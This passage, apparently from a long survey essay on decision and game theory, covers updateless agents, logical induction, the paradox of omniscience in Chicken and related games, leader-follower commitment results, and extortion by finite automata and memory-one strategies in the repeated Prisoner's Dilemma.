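He also describes a problem, Troll Bridge, where no choice of *f* seems to help. The agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 5 for staying put. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, exactly when the agent crosses as one of its random experiments. Crossing for good reasons is therefore safe. But if the agent could prove that crossing leads to 0, it would cross only as an experiment, and crossing would lead to 0. The agent can thus prove that the claim is true if it is provable. By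 Löb's theorem, it can then prove that crossing leads to 0, so it stays put. A small *f* only postpones this, because *f* keeps growing with *n*.

Demski had not checked this proof in detail, and the researcher Paul Christiano doubted it. Christiano suggested testing it on a market where a trader with 90 percent of the initial money favors crossing. Demski expected that trader to go broke as soon as the market began proving that crossing is bad, but agreed that the argument needed a more thorough check.

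### Logical time

The agent's success depends on which computation uses the result of which, not on clock time, since the predictor fills the box before the agent acts whether the agent succeeds or fails. Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction, and others call this order of dependence *logical time*. One result is earlier than another in logical time if an agent or program uses it to work out the other. In the successful case, the agent chooses its policy, the predictor's forecast depends on that choice, and the agent's final beliefs depend on the forecast. The agent's choice of policy therefore comes before the forecast in logical time, and its action comes after. The notion is informal, and the order can be hard to establish when two programs reason about each other.

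A participant in the discussion of Soto's post questioned whether a program can go first in this way, because each program's output is already a mathematical fact and computing a decision only reveals it. Soto replied that neither program knows its own output or the other's until it has finished computing, and that until then each acts on its beliefs about how the two outputs are connected. A program can go first by settling its choice early, but it will then have thought less about the details of its strategy.

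### Approaches without an early choice

*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, by the forum author Diffractor, describes another theory that uses logical inductors. The theory treats the agent as an endless sequence of programs that choose from a fixed, finite set of actions, and concerns their long-run performance. Diffractor says basic questions about the theory's performance are unsettled. Demski thinks policy selection provides what people had hoped to get from this theory. An agent that has not yet computed the prediction can still believe that it will match the agent's policy.

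*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* removes running time from the problem by using oracles that no real agent has. The agent is never at a stage where it understands predictors but does not yet know this one's forecast, so it cannot choose early, and it takes both boxes.

### The demand game again

An agent with sensible beliefs has good reason to choose one-boxing early against Drescher's predictor. In the demand game, the stronger agent's best early choice depends on what it believes about its opponents.

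Suppose the agent considers three policies. It can *yield*, giving its best response to any demand; be *firm*, giving its best response to demands up to 5 and writing 5 against anything higher; or be *greedy*, always writing 9. Suppose also that it might meet three kinds of opponent. Adaptive opponents find out the agent's policy and make the demand that gets them the most, which is 9 against a yielding agent, 5 against a firm one and 1 against a greedy one. Stubborn opponents write 9 whatever the agent's policy, and even-split opponents always write 5.

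| Early beliefs about the opponent | Yield | Firm | Greedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% adaptive, 80% stubborn, 10% even-split | **$1.40** | $1.00 | $0.90 |
| 30% adaptive, 10% stubborn, 60% even-split | $3.40 | **$4.50** | $2.70 |
| 80% adaptive, 10% stubborn, 10% even-split | $1.40 | $4.50 | **$7.20** |

The percentages are invented, but the arithmetic shows that the same algorithm can recommend giving in, holding out for half, or taking nearly everything. An agent that is wrong about its opponents does badly. If it settles on the greedy policy and 80 percent of its opponents turn out to be stubborn, it averages 90 cents instead of the $1.40 it could have had. Its final beliefs can't correct the mistake, because it has already decided not to use them.

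An agent that can simulate its opponent could yield only to opponents who would have written 9 whatever it did. But opponents who can find out about this policy have a reason to write 9 regardless of what the agent does.

Two policy-selection agents may do worse still. If each initially believes that the other will adapt, both commit to 9 and get nothing, the outcome people fear from a commitment race. Demski expected play between such agents to change dramatically if their *f* differed. An agent with a smaller *f* can take the lead, provided the other agent learns of that choice before making its own.

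### Soto's argument

Soto was responding to a slogan he had heard in discussions of conflict between AI systems, that superintelligences will avoid such problems because they will "just be updateless". He argues that being updateless means doing what looks best from one's *prior*, the beliefs one held before learning more. Bargaining therefore remains difficult, because it is difficult to have the right prior.

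Soto describes a trade-off. An agent that lets its action depend on some fact can respond well when the fact turns out to matter, but it also gives power over its action to anyone who can influence that fact, as the human does by writing 9. Soto argues that the agent can't escape this by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. If the procedure for deciding depends on what the agent has learned, others can exploit it as before. If it doesn't, the agent is being updateless and relying on its prior. When he and Demski built logical learning into their own framework, what to update on remained a free parameter.

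Yudkowsky objected that updatelessness has never meant avoiding information. An updateless agent can learn freely because it responds to each new fact as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed and said he had caricatured such agents in places, but he argued that the past self still has to decide which facts may affect which actions, and that no rule for this works for every set of beliefs. Agents that start from different beliefs will choose different policies, and these may clash. The demand-game table supports his argument, because the recommended action differs from row to row even for an agent that handles information flawlessly.

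In his comments, Soto also questions the hope that very intelligent agents will find a way to coordinate. Greater intelligence reliably helps with tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go. But as a player improves, beating a copy of itself gets harder, and he thinks bargaining is more like this. More capable agents find better ways both to cooperate and to trick each other. He grants that cooperation might improve faster, but calls this an additional assumption.

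Another commenter proposed that an agent should update on computations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it still pays when the mugger tosses a real coin. The commenter accepted that it would lose when the coin is a digit of pi, since such cases seemed rare. But it would also lose in Drescher's problem, where it would run the predictor and take both boxes, and in the demand game, where it would simulate the human and write 1. The commenter suggested that the agent could protect itself in other ways, such as building a second agent bound to a policy. Soto answered that it would have to decide on this before it had thought much about anything, so the commitment might be bad. He added that other agents might not give up the advantage of committing early just because this one had.

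Another participant thought updatelessness was the wrong thing to blame, because people want a decision theory that reduces games with several players to problems with one, which is possible only in very simple situations. Soto largely agreed. He thinks the obstacle is unavoidable in principle, but that practical measures suited to real agents might shrink it greatly.

He leaves open which kind of agent would last longer. An updateless agent that commits to an aggressive policy bets heavily on its prior and may be ruined if the prior is wrong. An updateful agent avoids clashes, but others may exploit it until it has little left.

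### Where the theory stands

Demski's question about when to stop computing has had no general answer. About seven years after his post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested adding a level, so that an earlier stage of the inductor decides how to use the stage that chooses the policy. Demski preferred to find a way to respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about. He wrote that an agent that ignores too much may hand control to entities we don't think exist, and one that takes too much into account may miss chances to cooperate. Soto, who had tried adding levels with Demski, reported that each one protects the agent from more harmful knowledge but gives more influence to a stage that has very little information.

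Soto's post mentions unpublished results by Diffractor suggesting that updateless policies that are not too hard to compute get good payoffs in the long run. The results assume that the world contains little information that is harmful to learn, which is doubtful when the other player is bargaining.

LessWrong's topic page *Agent Simulates Predictor* was still a stub in 2026. It lists eight posts, the newest about eight years old, though it may miss work published elsewhere or under other names. Soto considers the problem unsolvable in full generality, because an agent could know exactly which information to ignore only if it had already thought about all of it or started with lucky beliefs. He recommends studying the beliefs people actually have and the situations agents are likely to meet.

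## Theorems on single games: when prediction hurts the predictor

An agent only needs a way to set aside what it has computed in games where the computation harms it, and in many games it doesn't. Game theorists can identify the harmful cases from the payoffs, without considering programs or proofs.

In the tables below, the stronger agent chooses the row and the weaker agent chooses the column. Each cell lists the stronger agent's payoff first and the weaker agent's second. In some tables the numbers are only ranks, from 4 for a player's best outcome to 1 for its worst.

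### Chicken and the paradox of omniscience

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other. Each most wants to go straight while the other swerves, and least wants to crash.

| | Weaker agent swerves | Weaker agent drives straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Stronger agent swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Stronger agent drives straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither driver can predict the other, there are three stable outcomes. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other doesn't. In the third outcome, both choose at random, and if we treat the ranks as payoffs, each driver swerves half the time and averages 2.5.

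Suppose the stronger agent foresees the weaker agent's move and gives its best response. If the weaker agent swerves, the stronger one drives straight and the weaker one gets 2. If the weaker agent drives straight, the stronger one swerves and the weaker one gets 4. A weaker agent that knows this drives straight, so the stronger agent gets 2. This is the stronger agent's lowest payoff in any of the three stable outcomes, and it could have guaranteed itself that much by swerving without predicting anything.

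The political scientist Steven Brams gave this result its name in his 1983 book chapter *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*. His players are a superior being, who knows in advance what the other player will choose, and an ordinary person who is aware of this. He cites several earlier cases from economics in which extra information hurts the person who has it, including an auction with unequally informed bidders. He also suggests that the superior being's loss may be a drawback of knowing the future.

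Some participants in the forum discussion of the smaller demand game already knew the result as the saying that God loses at Chicken. One of them concluded that God would refuse to play or would change the payoffs, but pointed out that someone who is merely very good at prediction may not have those options. Another observed that a rock resting on the gas pedal beats any intelligent driver, so stupidity can be an advantage. Someone replied that the rock wins because it has nothing to lose. Unlike the rock, Brams's ordinary person dreads the crash and would swerve if the other driver were sure to go straight. This person can safely drive straight only because they know that the other driver will foresee it and cares about surviving.

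### Brams's survey of 78 games

There are 576 ways to fill a two-by-two table with strict ranks for both players. Many of these differ only in the order of the rows, columns or players, which leaves 78 distinct games. Brams found the paradox in six of them, including Chicken.

His criterion starts from the outcome that results when the superior being predicts and the person knows it. This outcome must be the person's best but not the superior being's best, and neither player may reach it by a *dominant strategy*, a choice that is best for a player whatever the other does. The second condition ensures that the prediction produces the outcome, since a superior being with a dominant strategy would make the same choice without foresight, and a person with one would make the same choice without knowing about the foresight.

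These conditions determine what the six games look like. The weaker agent's favorite outcome must be stable, because the stronger agent gives its best response to the weaker agent's choice, and the weaker agent can't improve on its favorite. Neither player has a dominant choice, so each must prefer to switch if the other does. The diagonally opposite cell is therefore stable too, and it is the stronger agent's favorite. Nine tables fit this description, but three of them are the same as others on the list with the players exchanged, which leaves Brams's six. Each game has two stable outcomes, and the players disagree about which is better. The stronger agent's foresight leads to the one the weaker agent prefers.

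The stronger agent does worse in some of the six games than in others. In Chicken it gets its third choice. In three of the other games it gets its second choice, and in the remaining two the result depends on which of the two roles it plays. In one of the milder cases, two friends want to spend the day together, but the stronger agent prefers the park and the weaker agent prefers the museum.

| | Weaker agent goes to the museum | Weaker agent goes to the park |
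| --- | --- | --- |
| **Stronger agent goes to the museum** | 3, 4 | 1, 1 |
| **Stronger agent goes to the park** | 2, 2 | 4, 3 |

The weaker agent goes to the museum, and the stronger one foresees this and follows, though it would have preferred to go elsewhere. But without any prediction the friends might have missed each other, which is worse for both, so foresight has not clearly harmed the stronger agent here. The harm is much clearer in Chicken.

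The smallest demand game, where each player asks for 1 or 2 out of 3, is not on Brams's list because it contains ties: a player who asks for 1 gets 1 whatever the other does. Chicken has no such tie, since a driver who swerves would rather the other swerved too. The stronger agent loses both games for the same reason.

Two more of the 78 games come close to the paradox. In these, the weaker agent can hold the stronger one to its third-best outcome but gets only its own second-best, and both players would prefer another outcome that they cannot reach. In the one shown in the following table, the weaker agent can leave a shared store open or guard it, and the stronger agent can take a little or a lot.

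| | Weaker agent leaves it open | Weaker agent guards it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Stronger agent takes a little** | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **Stronger agent takes a lot** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

When neither agent can predict the other, leaving the store open is a dominant strategy for the weaker agent, so the stronger agent takes a lot and gets its best payoff, 4. If the weaker agent knows that the stronger one will foresee its choice, it guards the store, because the stronger agent will then take only a little. The stronger agent's payoff falls to 2, and the weaker agent's rises from 2 to 3. Both would prefer that the store were open and the stronger agent took only a little, but the stronger agent's best response to foreseeing an open store is to take a lot.

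Prediction may hurt the predictor more often than six games out of 78, or eight with these two, would suggest. Brams counted kinds of payoff table, not how often people or machines meet them, and bargaining over a fixed sum is common. He also studied other kinds of superiority, such as the ability to keep moving after the other player has to stop, or to make threats when a game is repeated. *Superior Beings* reports that none of these powers makes any difference in 31 of the 57 games where no outcome is best for both players. In the preface to the second edition (2007), Brams stresses that the book does not test a theory against evidence; its results follow from the payoffs and rules he assumes.

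### Can further moves rescue the predictor?

Brams proposed to resolve the paradox by letting the players revise their choices. In his *theory of moves*, the two initial choices only fix a starting point. Either player may then switch, the other may switch in reply, and they continue in turn until one of them declines to switch. The players receive payoffs only for the final outcome.

In Chicken, suppose the weaker agent starts by driving straight and the stronger agent starts by swerving, so that the game begins at 2, 4. The stronger agent can now do the following:

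1. It switches to driving straight, which moves the game to 1, 1.
2. The weaker agent can stay there and get 1, or swerve and get 2. It swerves, which moves the game to 4, 2.
3. The stronger agent now has its best outcome and stays put.

The weaker agent can foresee this and does better to swerve before the stronger agent moves, which takes the game to 3, 3. If it waits, it gets only 2, so it might as well swerve at the start. Neither player gains by leaving 3, 3, because a driver who switches to going straight sets off the same sequence against itself and ends up with 2.

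The same kind of move is available in the five other games. The player who is not getting its best outcome can move to a cell that is bad for both, which the other player then has reason to leave. Since both players can do this, the result often depends on who is quicker or can hold out longer, rather than on foresight. Brams also found a second paradox of omniscience, again in six games, where further moves may not help.

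Jordan (2023) argues in *Game theory and omniscience* that there is no resolution for "normal games", in which each player chooses once. He adds that other divine attributes can also be liabilities in these games. Omniscience can also be an asset. For instance, players who each try to do the best for the others can leave everyone worse off, and Jordan thinks this could not happen to an omniscient player.

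Jordan is right about the games he has in mind. In the demand game, the stronger agent can't respond to a demand of 9 with an incompatible demand and then wait for a better offer. Brams's remedy works only if the players can leave the bad outcome before it counts, which might be possible in a price war between two firms but not after a car crash.

### Three games with other results

The paradox does not occur in many games that look equally competitive. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows one side of a coin. The stronger agent wins $1 from the weaker one if the sides match and loses $1 if they don't.

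| | Weaker agent shows heads | Weaker agent shows tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Stronger agent shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Stronger agent shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Without prediction, each player does best to choose at random, and both average zero. If the stronger agent can predict the weaker one's choice, it matches every time and wins $1 a round. Knowing this doesn't help the weaker agent, because whichever side it chooses, the stronger agent's best reply is to match it. In Chicken, by contrast, both players want to avoid the crash, so the weaker agent can use it as a threat.

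The Prisoner's Dilemma gives a third result. Here are the payoffs from the earlier case of the two identical programs:

| | Weaker agent cooperates | Weaker agent defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Stronger agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Stronger agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A stronger agent that best-responds to the move it foresees will defect whether that move is to cooperate or to defect. The weaker agent then gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it defects, and both get 1, just as they would without any prediction. The weaker agent can't win a concession because none of its choices changes the stronger agent's best reply.

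*Belief in God* (1982) describes a game between God and a human with a similar outcome. The players end up at (2, 3), with God's rank given first, although both prefer (3, 4). God's foresight does not cause this result, because he has a dominant strategy.

Prediction can help in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the predictor follows a different rule. Suppose it cooperates when it expects cooperation and defects when it expects defection, and its forecasts are right with probability *p*. The other player then averages 2*p* from cooperating and 3 − 2*p* from defecting, so it does better by cooperating when *p* is above 3/4. Brams describes how to calculate such thresholds from the payoffs. But this predictor is not best-responding, since against a cooperator it gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting.

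In a trust game, a best-responding predictor is good for both sides. The stronger agent is an investor who can keep $1 or give it to the weaker agent. If it gives the dollar, the money grows, and the weaker agent can share the proceeds or take everything.

| | Weaker agent shares | Weaker agent takes everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Stronger agent invests** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Stronger agent keeps the dollar** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

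An investor who can't predict expects the weaker agent to take everything, so it keeps the dollar and the weaker agent gets nothing. If the investor can foresee what the weaker agent would do with the money, the weaker agent has a reason to be someone who shares. By sharing, it gets $2 instead of nothing, and the investor gets $2 instead of $1. This requires the weaker agent to share once it has the money, even though taking everything would then pay more.

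### Committing to odds

So far, the weaker agent has chosen a single action and the stronger agent has foreseen it. A player can also use a *mixed strategy*, which selects each action with a set probability. In matching pennies, a weaker agent that picks heads or tails with equal probability averages zero, even if the stronger agent knows the probabilities, as long as the stronger agent can't foresee the choice itself. A software agent may not be able to keep that choice secret. If its "random" numbers come from a formula, a stronger agent that runs the whole program will compute them too.

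When the follower knows only the odds of the leader's moves, leading is never worse than moving at the same time, apart from complications over ties. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that the leader's possible payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as those it gets in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game, including *correlated equilibria*, in which both players see signals, such as a traffic light, before they choose. An earlier version, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), states that these payoffs form an interval, which is a single number in games without coincidental ties.

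A leader that can commit to probabilities over its moves can usually get at least its payoff from any equilibrium of the simultaneous game, to within as small a margin as it likes. It can commit to the probabilities it uses in that equilibrium, and the follower's equilibrium choice is still a best reply to them. If the follower has another best reply that is worse for the leader, the leader can usually shift its probabilities slightly to make the follower prefer the reply that is better for the leader. Other probabilities may give the leader a higher payoff.

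The theorem protects only the leader. The follower still gets at least what it could have guaranteed without any information, because its best reply to a known strategy is at least as good as any choice made without knowing that strategy. This minimum is 2 in Chicken, which is exactly what the stronger agent gets, and zero in the demand game.

In the following game, the leader can get a higher payoff by committing to probabilities over its actions than by committing to a single action. The weaker agent leads with X or Y, and the stronger agent follows with A or B.

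| | Weaker agent chooses X | Weaker agent chooses Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Stronger agent chooses A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stronger agent chooses B** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |

In simultaneous play, the leader chooses X because it pays more whatever the follower does. The follower chooses A, and the leader gets 1. If the leader commits to Y, the follower chooses B, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to choosing Y just over half the time, the follower still prefers B, and the leader averages almost 2.5. The follower then averages about one half, compared with 1 in the other two cases.

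Mixing helps here for a general reason. According to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), if no ties interfere and a single action is the best possible commitment, then that action and the follower's best reply form an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Suppose instead that the leader could earn more from another action while the follower's reply stayed the same. The leader could then play that other action with a probability too small to change the follower's reply and earn slightly more, so the original action would not have been the best commitment.

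The demand of 9 is a commitment to an equilibrium strategy, because demands of 9 and 1 are already best responses to each other. In that game and in Chicken, prediction only determines which existing equilibrium the players reach. In the game with the shared store, guarding is not a best response to modest taking, so the weaker agent must do better by mixing than by always guarding. If it guards half the time and the stronger agent breaks ties in its favor, the stronger agent still takes only a little. Treating the ranks as payoffs again, both gain from the uncertainty, with the weaker agent averaging 3.5 instead of 3 and the stronger agent 2.5 instead of 2.

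The trust game has the opposite result. If the weaker agent commits to sharing only slightly more than half the time, the investor still does better by investing. The weaker agent then averages almost $2.50, while the investor averages barely more than the $1 it could have kept. Prediction helps both sides when the weaker agent must either share or not, but a weaker agent that can commit to a probability of sharing can take nearly all of the gain.

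### How much leading can be worth

Letchford's *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (2013) studies games with a leader and a follower. It measures the advantage of leading as the leader's payoff with commitment divided by its payoff without, in a chapter that draws on joint work with Dmytro Korzhyk and Vincent Conitzer. In the game with X and Y, this ratio is 2 if the leader commits to a single action and 2.5 if it commits to a probability for each action.

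Letchford proves that, even in two-by-two games, there is no upper limit on the ratio of what the leader gets by committing to what it gets in simultaneous play. If we change the leader's payoffs of 3 and 2 in the bottom row to 100 and 99, it still gets 1 in simultaneous play but now gets 99 by committing to Y, and larger numbers make the ratio as large as we like. The follower gets 1 either way, so the leader's gain need not come at the follower's expense. There is also no limit to how much more the leader can get by committing to odds than by committing to a single action. If its payoffs in the bottom row are 100 and 2, it gets 2 by committing to Y, but nearly 51 by committing to choose Y just over half the time.

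The structure of some games does impose a limit. In Letchford's traffic games, each of *n* drivers picks a route, and the cost of using a road rises in proportion to the number of drivers on it. Commitment can cut a driver's cost by a factor of at most *n*. The proof compares the game with an empty network:

1. Alone on the roads, the driver would take the cheapest route, at some cost *c*.
2. With everyone else present, that route costs at most *nc*, because at worst all *n* drivers use every road on it.
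3. No commitment can bring the cost below *c*, because other drivers can only add to it.

Letchford also constructs networks that come as close to this limit as one likes. With two drivers, the first can commit to a small detour that makes an approach road slightly more crowded. The second driver then takes a different road, which leaves the slow main road to the first driver and cuts the first driver's travel time nearly in half.

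People already use commitment to odds to protect real places. Letchford lists scheduling systems built on this theory, including one used since 2007 for vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and another for Coast Guard patrols in Boston. The guards lead, and an attacker can watch them for weeks and learn how often they cover each target, but not where they will be on a given day. In these games too, commitment can multiply the defender's payoff by an arbitrarily large factor, but such extreme ratios come from specially built payoff tables and don't indicate the typical gain.

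### A test for any payoff table

These results can be used to check whether a known ability to predict will hurt the stronger agent in a particular game. In the payoff table, the stronger agent chooses the row and the weaker agent chooses the column.

1. In each column, mark the stronger agent's best reply. If the same row wins in every column, stop there, because prediction changes nothing.
2. Among the marked cells, find the one the weaker agent likes best. This is the outcome if the weaker agent knows that the other will foresee its move and best-respond.
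3. Find the marked cells where the weaker agent couldn't do better by switching columns. These are the stable outcomes of simultaneous play. If there are none, work out the average payoffs when both players randomize.
4. Compare the stronger agent's payoff in step 2 with its payoffs in step 3. If the first is lower, prediction hurts. If there are several stable outcomes, prediction costs the stronger agent its chance of the ones it likes better.
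5. If the weaker agent can hide its random draws, repeat step 2 with mixed strategies. In a table with two columns, it is enough to try each column alone and the odds at which the stronger agent's best reply changes.

If several replies tie in a column, the weaker agent may have to leave the stronger agent a little extra, as it does by demanding 9 instead of 10.

The first four steps give these results for the games above:

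| Game | Neither player predicts | Weaker agent knows the stronger one predicts | Effect on the stronger agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chicken | 2, 4 or 4, 2 | 2, 4 | Loses its chance of 4 |
| Museum or park | 3, 4 or 4, 3 | 3, 4 | Loses its chance of 4 but is sure to meet its friend |
| Shared store | 4, 2 | 2, 3 | Loses |
| Demand game | Any split of $10 | $1, $9 | Gets the smallest share above zero |
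| Matching pennies | 0, 0 on average | 1, −1 | Gains |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | None |
| Trust game | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | Gains |

The test is reliable only if the payoffs are accurate. Brams notes that he has argued elsewhere against Chicken as the best model of the Cuban missile crisis. Even a small change in how a player ranks the outcomes can change the test's result. If a driver in Chicken came to regard swerving alone as worse than a crash, driving straight would become its dominant strategy, and it could predict the other driver without losing anything.

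## Models of repeated play and of populations

A payoff table describes a single meeting. When two players meet many times, the stronger one can learn how the weaker one behaves by playing, without reading its program. It can also refuse a greedy demand in one round in the hope of a better offer later. Even with these options, in some games the stronger player ends up in the same position as the machine that writes 1.

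### A machine with three states

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak*, studied a game that two players repeat forever. One player can use any strategy, while the other must play through a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies an action, and a rule determines the next state from the current one and the opponent's latest action. Each player cares only about its long-run average payoff.

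The Prisoner's Dilemma shows what such a machine can do. Suppose both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player 0. The weaker player builds this machine, which starts in the state called "toll":

| State | Machine's action | Next state if the stronger player cooperates | Next state if the stronger player defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
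| Toll | Defects | Reward | Toll |
| Reward | Cooperates | Toll | Penalty |
| Penalty | Defects | Toll | Penalty |

The stronger player can get three different long-run averages by repeating a simple pattern:

- If it always defects, the machine never leaves the toll state, and both players get 1 a round.
- If it always cooperates, it gets 0 and 3 in turn, which averages 1.5. The weaker player gets 4 and 3 in turn, which averages 3.5.
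- If it pays the toll but defects in the reward state, it gets 0 and then 4, and has to cooperate through the penalty state for another 0 before the cycle can start again. That averages 1.33.

Any other way of playing mixes these patterns, so 1.5 is the most the stronger player can average. If the weaker player had used tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move, the stronger player's best reply would have been to cooperate every time, and both would have averaged 3. Compared with tit for tat, the three-state machine raises the weaker player's average by half a point, to 3.5, and halves the stronger player's, to 1.5.

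A larger machine could cooperate even less often. The stronger player will keep cooperating as long as it averages more than the 1 it can get by always defecting, so the machine needs to cooperate in just over a third of the rounds. The weaker player then averages almost 3.67. This strategy corresponds to demanding 9 instead of 10 in the demand game.

### Why the stronger player goes along

Gilboa and Samet limited the weaker player to *connected* automata. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, define an automaton as connected if some sequence of the opponent's moves leads from any state to any other. The three-state machine is connected. Whatever the stronger player tries, it can later bring the machine back to any state, so a bad experiment lowers its payoff for only a limited number of rounds, which doesn't affect an average over infinitely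 many. The stronger player can experiment until it knows the machine well enough and then repeat the best pattern forever.

Without connectedness, a single experiment can do permanent harm. One machine might cooperate forever if its opponent first defects, and defect forever if its opponent first cooperates. Another might do the reverse. The opponent can't tell them apart before making its first move, so no strategy is best against both. Fortnow and Whang call such machines vengeful. They prove a weaker result that covers these machines. Some strategy is eventually best against every finite automaton, provided we compare it only with strategies that make the same moves during an initial "grace period".

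Gilboa and Samet show that when the weaker player is a connected automaton, the stronger player has a dominant strategy, one that is best against every such machine. In the repeated game, this strategy learns about the machine and then gives the best response, so the stronger player's actions depend on which machine it meets. The weaker player can therefore work out the outcome each machine would produce and build the one that gives it the highest payoff. Gilboa and Samet say that in some cases the weaker player can use this to "blackmail" the stronger one, although a dominant strategy would protect the stronger player from exploitation in a single game.

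Once the weaker player has built the three-state machine, refusing the toll only lowers the stronger player's average from 1.5 to 1. Refusal can help only if the weaker player expects it when choosing a machine. A proof of dominance compares strategies against machines that are already built, so it doesn't show which strategy the stronger player would most like to be known for.

### How long the learning takes

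Time spent learning does not lower a player's payoff in this model, because only the infinite average counts, but learning can take a very long time. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine that defects until its opponent plays a particular sequence of moves, which acts as a password. After that it cooperates as long as the opponent defects, and it starts over if the opponent cooperates. A machine with *n* states can hold a password of *n* − 1 moves. However the opponent plays, some password of that length will not come up in the first 2^(*n* − 1) rounds. With 21 states, that is more than a million rounds, in each of which the opponent gets at most 1 instead of 4.

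A self-interested weaker player wouldn't choose this machine, because it earns nothing once the opponent finds the password. The player does better with a machine whose demands the opponent can discover quickly. An opponent can learn how the three-state machine reacts in a few rounds, but if it doesn't know how many states the machine has, it can never rule out that some untried sequence of moves would uncover a better pattern.

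The weaker player must also be weak enough. Suppose it can use any program whose computing time per round is polynomial in the number of rounds played. Fortnow and Whang prove that, for the Prisoner's Dilemma, there is a program of this kind against which no strategy is best, even after a grace period, so the stronger player has no dominant strategy for the weaker one to rely on.

### Games in which the weaker player loses

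Gilboa and Samet get the opposite result for zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. The stronger player can push the automaton's long-run payoff down to its *security level*, the most the automaton can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. This works against any finite automaton, connected or not. In matching pennies, an automaton that doesn't randomize loses $1 a round once the stronger player has learned to predict it.

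Fortnow and Whang point to a difference in payoffs between the two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stronger player can get 4 if the machine cooperates but only 1 if it defects, so the machine can reward or punish earlier behavior. In matching pennies, the machine can't do this, because a player that foresees its move wins whatever the move is. Learning is also faster in matching pennies, where the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially with the number of states.

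These results compare a finite machine with an unlimited player. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, instead compares two finite machines and asks how much larger one must be to profit in a zero-sum game. Both players may pick their machines at random. He proves that the larger machine's advantage vanishes in the limit unless its size grows exponentially with the smaller one's. If one machine has the square or the cube of the other's number of states, for example, the average payoff still approaches that of a single game between equals as both machines grow.

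The smaller player protects itself by randomizing before play begins. In matching pennies, it flips a coin *n* times and builds a machine that repeats those *n* results forever. The larger machine could win by learning the sequence, but it can only store what it learns in its states. From any one starting state, it does noticeably better than average against only a tiny fraction of the sequences. This fraction shrinks exponentially as *n* grows, so the larger machine needs a number of states exponential in *n* to beat most sequences.

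Ben-Porath also describes a larger machine that always wins. It tracks the opponent's moves until it has identified the opponent, or can at least predict it, and then switches to a component built for that opponent. It is large enough if its number of states equals the number of machines the smaller player could build multiplied by the number of states in each. When both players have two actions, this formula gives 256 states for beating every two-state machine, 52,488 for three-state machines and about 7.8 billion for five-state machines.

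For two-player games that are not zero-sum, Ben-Porath finds that moderately unequal machines can reach almost any outcome that gives both players at least what they can guarantee themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, these outcomes include 3 for each player and the three-state machine's split of 1.5 and 3.5. A moderate advantage in size therefore does not determine who gets the larger share.

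Extra capacity can help when the weaker side has no such threat. *The evolution of rationality and the Red Queen* (Robson, 2003) studies natural selection in a zero-sum game between one long-lived, well-informed player and a series of short-lived opponents. A sufficiently longer memory is an advantage in this game. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) studies games in which players' payoffs shrink the longer they compute. One of these games has equilibria in which the player with much more computing power wins.

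### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

The three-state machine works by threatening its opponent with a worse state. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that remember only the previous round and still fix how the two players divide their gains. They derive most of their results for general payoffs and illustrate them with the conventional values: 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. The following strategy, which they call extortionate, cooperates with a probability that depends on what happened last time:

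| Previous round | Probability that the extorter cooperates |
| --- | --- |
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Let *X* be the extorter's average payoff and *Y* the opponent's. Press and Dyson prove that *X* − 1 = 3(*Y* − 1) whatever the opponent does. Each player would get 1 if both always defected, and the extorter's gain above that is three times its opponent's.

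If the opponent always cooperates, the probabilities in the table lead the extorter to cooperate in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. The opponent gets 3 in those rounds and nothing in the others, so it averages 21/11, or 1.91. The extorter gets 3 in those rounds and 5 in the others, so it averages 41/11, or 3.73. If the opponent always defects, the two soon defect together, and the extorter never cooperates again, so both get 1 per round from then on. The opponent's best reply is to cooperate every time, although this gives the extorter most of the benefit.

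If the extorter instead chooses a ratio of five to one, it gets at most 3.94 and its opponent gets 1.59. As the ratio rises without limit, the extorter's best possible score approaches 4.33 and the opponent's falls toward 1, at which point the opponent has no reason to cooperate.

A longer memory doesn't raise the opponent's maximum score. The extorter reacts only to the previous round, so remembering earlier rounds affects the scores only by changing how often the opponent cooperates after each of the four possible results. For any strategy with a longer memory, some strategy that remembers one round cooperates equally often after each result and gets the same scores. An opponent that analyzes the last thousand moves therefore still gets at most 1.91.

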